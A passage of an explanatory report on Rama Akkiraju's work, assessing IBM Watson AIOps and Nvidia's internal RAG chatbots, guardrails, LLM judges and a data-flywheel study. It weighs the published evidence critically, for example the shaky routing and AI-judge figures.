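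IBM published little evidence of how well Watson AIOps worked. In its launch announcement, IBM (2020) cited an estimate that an outage costs about $260,000 an hour and a forecast that companies using AI would respond to customers and competitors 50 percent faster by 2024. Both figures came from market research firms, and neither measured the performance of Watson AIOps. The announcement credits IBM Research with much of the underlying technology but does not mention Akkiraju, so it does not help establish her contribution.

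IBM also described a simulation in which the software detected anomalies in real time and used log data to trace them to their root cause. David Almendros, AI director at the Spanish bank CaixaBank, said the software helped the bank's engineers respond "faster and much more effectively", but did not say by how much. A stronger test would compare repair times with and without the software and count how often it identified the right cause.

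## Nvidia: chatbots and agents for the company's own staff

Akkiraju's customers at Nvidia are her own colleagues, whereas at IBM Watson they were other companies. Nvidia describes the work in a profile of Sidney Knowles, a machine learning engineer in its enterprise AI and automation team who has co-written two papers with Akkiraju. The team may have dozens of projects under way at once, from IT support to supply chain planning. Knowles works mainly on a chatbot for the company intranet and on a personal assistant that other teams can connect to their own agents.

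Some projects begin when a department such as finance or HR brings in a prototype and asks for help making it reliable. Others begin with an Nvidia product that the team tries out on staff before customers get it, so that its developers can learn what went wrong. This matters when judging the team's published results, because Nvidia sells the products the team tests.

### Three chatbots

Akkiraju, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FACTS About Building Retrieval Augmented Generation-based Chatbots*, describe three chatbots the team had built by July 2024.

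| Chatbot | Subject | Documents | Must follow access rules | Stage in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVInfo | Company information in general, such as whether staff can park overnight at headquarters | About 500 million | Yes | Early-access testing |
| NVHelp | IT help and HR benefits | About 2,000 | Yes | In regular use |
| Scout | Nvidia's financial results, from public sources | About 4,000 | No | In regular use |

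All three use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to answer questions and write. An LLM's training data doesn't include a company's private documents or anything written after the training ended, so the team used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant documents and the LLM then answers from them.

Akkiraju is the first of the paper's 37 authors. Unlike the author lists on her web services papers, this one isn't alphabetical, so her place is better evidence that she led the work. Anbang Xu and Pritam Gundecha, two of her co-authors on the maturity framework at IBM, are also on the list.

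"FACTS" stands for five things the authors think a company chatbot has to get right:

- Freshness: answers should reflect the company's current documents. This takes up the largest part of the paper, which lists 15 "control points" where a RAG system can go wrong.
- Architecture: departments were starting to build their own chatbots and repeating one another's work. The team built a shared platform, NVBot, on which developers can choose their own LLM and database but use common login, security and monitoring software.
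- Cost: fees for commercial LLMs add up across many projects. Nvidia's IT department sends requests to outside models through a "gateway" that tracks spending and keeps a record of what goes in and out.
- Testing: a small change to a prompt, the written instructions an LLM receives, can alter its answers in unexpected ways. The authors recommend repeating the full set of tests after every change.
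- Security: a chatbot must not show employees documents they have no right to see, or reveal sensitive information in its answers.

### One question, step by step

One of the paper's sample questions for NVHelp is how to enroll in the employee stock purchase plan. Judging by the control points, a system like NVHelp would copy in the benefits pages before any employee asks, split them into short passages and label each with details such as its title and date. It would also convert each passage into numbers that reflect its meaning, as the tweet study did with words.

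1. **Access rights.** The search covers only documents this employee may open. The team chose a search product specifically because it could follow the permissions already set on each document.
2. **Rephrasing.** An LLM rewrites the question to make it easier to search for, perhaps as "steps and deadlines for joining the Nvidia employee stock purchase plan".
3. **Retrieval.** The system looks for passages with a similar meaning. The team found that this kind of search handled names of people, places and companies badly, so it recommends combining it with an ordinary keyword search.
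4. **Reranking.** A second program reorders the results. The plan's own enrollment guide should now come ahead of a page that mentions the plan in passing.
5. **Guardrails.** A guardrail is a check on a question or an answer that blocks or changes content that breaks a rule. At this stage, the system can also drop passages that contain sensitive information.
6. **Answer.** The LLM writes a reply from the remaining passages. In some subjects it also receives details about the employee, which would help if the plan's terms differ between countries.
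7. **Citation.** The software adds links to the passages it used. The authors advise against leaving this to the LLM, which could cite the wrong page or invent one.

A mistake in an early step can make the final answer wrong. If the splitting step separates an enrollment deadline from the heading that names the country it applies to, the LLM may confidently give the wrong date. The paper reports that labeling, splitting, rephrasing and reranking, which all happen before the LLM starts writing, had the most effect on the quality of answers.

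Some questions to Scout need more than one search, such as a request to compare Nvidia's revenue over four quarters and explain the changes. The team built an agent that breaks such a question into parts and answers them separately. They also retrained the model that turns Scout's passages into numbers, but saw no significant improvement and were collecting better examples to try again.

A chatbot that follows access rights can still expose confidential files. A file's settings may mistakenly let every employee open it. Employees don't, because they don't know it is there, but a good chatbot will find it. Nvidia responded by starting a project to classify documents by sensitivity and keep the sensitive ones away from its chatbots. The paper advises other companies to sort out their documents before launching a chatbot.

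### Open models, guardrails and AI judges

The team compared GPT-4, then a leading commercial model from OpenAI, with several open models, which companies can download and run themselves. The test used about 245 questions from NVHelp. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, did well on several measures of answer quality and was acceptably fast. Akkiraju and colleagues concluded that open models were becoming a cheaper alternative for many uses.

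That was a 2024 result on IT and HR questions, and both models are now long out of date. Nvidia had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the chips and software companies need to run open models themselves, and the paper recommends some of that software. Still, the general advice is sensible. A company that only needs to answer questions about benefits should test whether a smaller model is good enough before paying for a larger one.

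The team first wrote many of NVInfo's guardrails into its prompts, but found that not all LLMs followed them consistently. A model may misread a rule in a prompt or give it too little weight. This was a particular problem for NVBot because developers could switch models, and a prompt that worked with one LLM might fail with another. The team then used NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit, to move the rules into separate checks, one on the question before it reaches the LLM and one on the answer before it reaches the employee.

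A separate check runs whether or not the LLM follows its instructions, and developers can test it on its own. It can still miss things, especially if it also relies on a language model. The team's experience supports the design, but the paper doesn't report how often the prompts failed or how much the new checks helped.

They also warned against relying only on LLMs to grade a chatbot's answers. They recommended automatic grading as a supplement to human reviewers, whose judgments they considered better. Checking answers by hand is slow, so developers often use a second LLM to grade them. But if that LLM has the same biases as the chatbot, it may mark the same mistakes as correct, and a team that then adjusts its chatbot to get higher grades will make those biases stronger.

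### The data flywheel

In July 2024, the team was collecting user feedback but had no system for learning from it. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes the system the team built next. A data flywheel is a repeated cycle in which failures seen in use become training data for the next version, much as the maturity framework had recommended. Akkiraju is the last of the 12 authors, a position that often goes to the senior member of a group, and six of the others had also worked on the FACTS paper. A version of the study appeared in March 2026 in the industry track of EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

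By then NVInfo had become NVInfo AI, available to more than 30,000 employees. About 800 people used it each week, asking around 2,000 different questions, and answers took about 12 seconds on average. A "router" model sent each question to one of seven "experts", separate search systems for subjects including company policies, public holidays, financial results and cafeteria menus. Another expert covered both IT help and HR benefits.

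The team organized its work with a cycle called MAPE, for monitor, analyze, plan and execute. IBM had introduced it years earlier for computer systems that manage themselves.

**Monitor.** Employees could rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down and add a comment. Over three months, the team collected 729 positive and 495 negative responses. The system also recorded which expert it had chosen, how it had rephrased the question and what it had found, so engineers could trace a bad answer to its cause.

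**Analyze.** The team looked for two kinds of error among the 495 negative responses. They attributed 26 of them, or 5.25 percent, to routing errors. In one, an employee asked how many vacation days Nvidia gives in Canada, and the router chose the public holidays expert when the answer was in the company's policies. After reading 250 of the responses, the team estimated that rephrasing errors accounted for about 3.2 percent. In one, the system interpreted "RESS" as "Resource" instead of Real Estate and Site Services, so it searched for the wrong department.

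For the router, the team combined 729 original examples with 32 corrected ones and removed duplicates, which left 685. For rephrasing, they had only ten clear failures. They picked four and had Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model, write 5,000 similar examples.

**Execute.** The team used these examples to fine-tune smaller models, which means training them further for a particular task. Their method, LoRA, adds a small number of adjustable values and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The original models had 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the main replacements had 8 billion.

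| Task | Model | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Original, 70 billion parameters | 96% | 0.26 seconds |
| Routing | 8 billion, no extra training | 14% | 0.08 seconds |
| Routing | 8 billion, with an adapted prompt | 86% | 0.08 seconds |
| Routing | 8 billion, fine-tuned | 96% | 0.08 seconds |
| Rephrasing | Original, 70 billion parameters | 73.8% | 1.9 seconds |
| Rephrasing | 8 billion, fine-tuned | 77.5% | 1.1 seconds |

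Before fine-tuning, the small router did about as well as picking one of the seven experts at random. After fine-tuning, it matched a model almost nine times its size (rounded to ten in the paper) and took about 70 percent less time. Even a model with 1 billion parameters reached 94 percent accuracy. This is good evidence that a narrow task like routing doesn't need a large model.

### How much the flywheel improved

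The results give much less evidence about whether employees got better answers. Routing and rephrasing errors together accounted for 8.45 percent of the negative responses, so more than nine in ten had other causes. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that finding, ranking and writing up the information still needed work. The two new models also save only about one second out of 12, if each step runs once per question. The study reports results for the two steps but no new score for complete answers, and no later count of thumbs-down responses to compare with the first 495.

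The routing score may also overstate the original model's accuracy. The number of "original" examples, 729, equals the number of answers that got a thumbs-up. If the team treated the large router's choice as correct in all of those cases, it was marked wrong only in the 32 corrected ones and would score about 96 percent almost automatically. In that case the small router mostly learned to copy the large one. That is still useful for saving time and money, but it doesn't show that the new router solves the original problem of mistakes on unusual questions.

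The evidence on rephrasing is weaker. Llama 3.1 405B wrote 5,000 examples based on four real failures, and both the training and test sets came from them. A model can do well on such a test by learning patterns in the writing of the LLM that generated it. The test set had about 500 examples, so the gain of 3.7 percentage points amounts to fewer than 20 more correct answers and could be partly luck. The paper does show the RESS question working after the change. The new model left the acronym as it was, which is sensible when an abbreviation is unfamiliar.

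The study also shows why the FACTS paper expressed distrust of AI judges. An LLM attributed 140 of the 495 bad answers to routing errors, but human reviewers agreed in only 32 cases (the study elsewhere counts 26, without explaining the difference). More than three-quarters of the LLM's attributions were therefore wrong. Yet the study calls the method excellent and says it detected routing errors at a rate of 77 percent. That figure might be the share of all 495 answers that the LLM classified correctly, but a judge that never reported a routing error would have scored about 94 percent. The LLM reduced the number of answers that people had to read, but using its judgments alone as training data would have taught the new router many mistakes.

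It is also unclear how typical the feedback was. Sylendran Arunagiri, who works on Nvidia's generative AI platforms, gave a different account of how the team collected it. In *Effective AI Agents Need Data Flywheels, Not The Next Biggest LLM*, Arunagiri (2025) said the team sent employees a form asking them to submit some questions and rate whether the answers were useful. People testing a chatbot on request may ask different things from people who need an answer for their work. The form might also explain why 60 percent of the responses were positive, although, according to the paper, users are more likely to report bad answers than good ones.

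Outsiders can't check any of this, because the questions and documents are private. Nvidia also sells the NeMo software that the team used and that both the paper and the talk recommend. The measurements may still be right, and the team published several facts that don't help sell the software, including the small share of errors they had fixed. But Nvidia can choose which projects to write about. A more convincing test would give some employees the old version and others the new one, then have reviewers grade the answers without knowing which version produced them.

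Nvidia's figures for its other agents are harder to assess. In a case study of its internal AI platform, Nvidia says agents did more than 16 years' worth of hardware engineering work in one year and more than 18 years' worth of software development in just over a year. It doesn't explain how it converted the agents' output into years of human work, or whether it subtracted the time engineers spent checking it. Its supply chain figure is more concrete, with a daily planning task cut from three hours to 10 minutes.

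### What Akkiraju has said publicly

Akkiraju's public comments at Nvidia are mostly about how companies should organize their AI work. On the company's AI Podcast, she advised developers to "treat AI like a new layer in the development stack", according to Nvidia. The stack is the set of software layers an application depends on, such as its database and user interface. On this view, developers should include AI in an application's design from the start rather than treat it as a separate tool.

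She also argued that companies need AI platform architects, people who turn a business goal into a technical design. They have to decide how documents get into the system, who may see them, and how to test the results. This fits the FACTS paper, in which most of the difficulties came from the parts of the system around the LLM. She expected companies to use more specialized models and hardware. She also expected agents to become more independent, which would require better ways of managing what they remember.

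Akkiraju told The Female Quotient that a shared platform lets teams spend their time on business problems instead of assembling tools. According to Nvidia's case study, the company is moving hundreds of AI projects onto one platform with the same security, privacy and compliance rules, connected to more than 1.1 billion internal documents. Shared rules save work and make it harder for a team to skip the safety checks. But a fault in a common guardrail could affect every project that relies on it, so the shared parts need the most testing.

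In the same profile, Akkiraju said the biggest misconception about AI is that it can replace human judgment. She sees its value in adding to people's expertise, and suggests that beginners automate one repetitive daily task and build from there. Her team's work gives her view some support, since it took human reviewers to discover that the AI judge was usually wrong about the router. She offered the view as a general principle and did not say which decisions a company should always leave to people.

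These statements come from Nvidia's own website or a promotional profile, where nobody was likely to press her on the disadvantages. News and web searches under her name turned up no statement on AI regulation or the wider risks of advanced AI, though she may have discussed them in talks or interviews the searches missed. The risks she has written about at Nvidia are mainly those of a company using AI internally, such as leaked documents, wrong answers and high costs. The FACTS paper mentions fairness and toxic content only briefly, and explains that the work concentrated on protecting company information because all the chatbots were for internal use.
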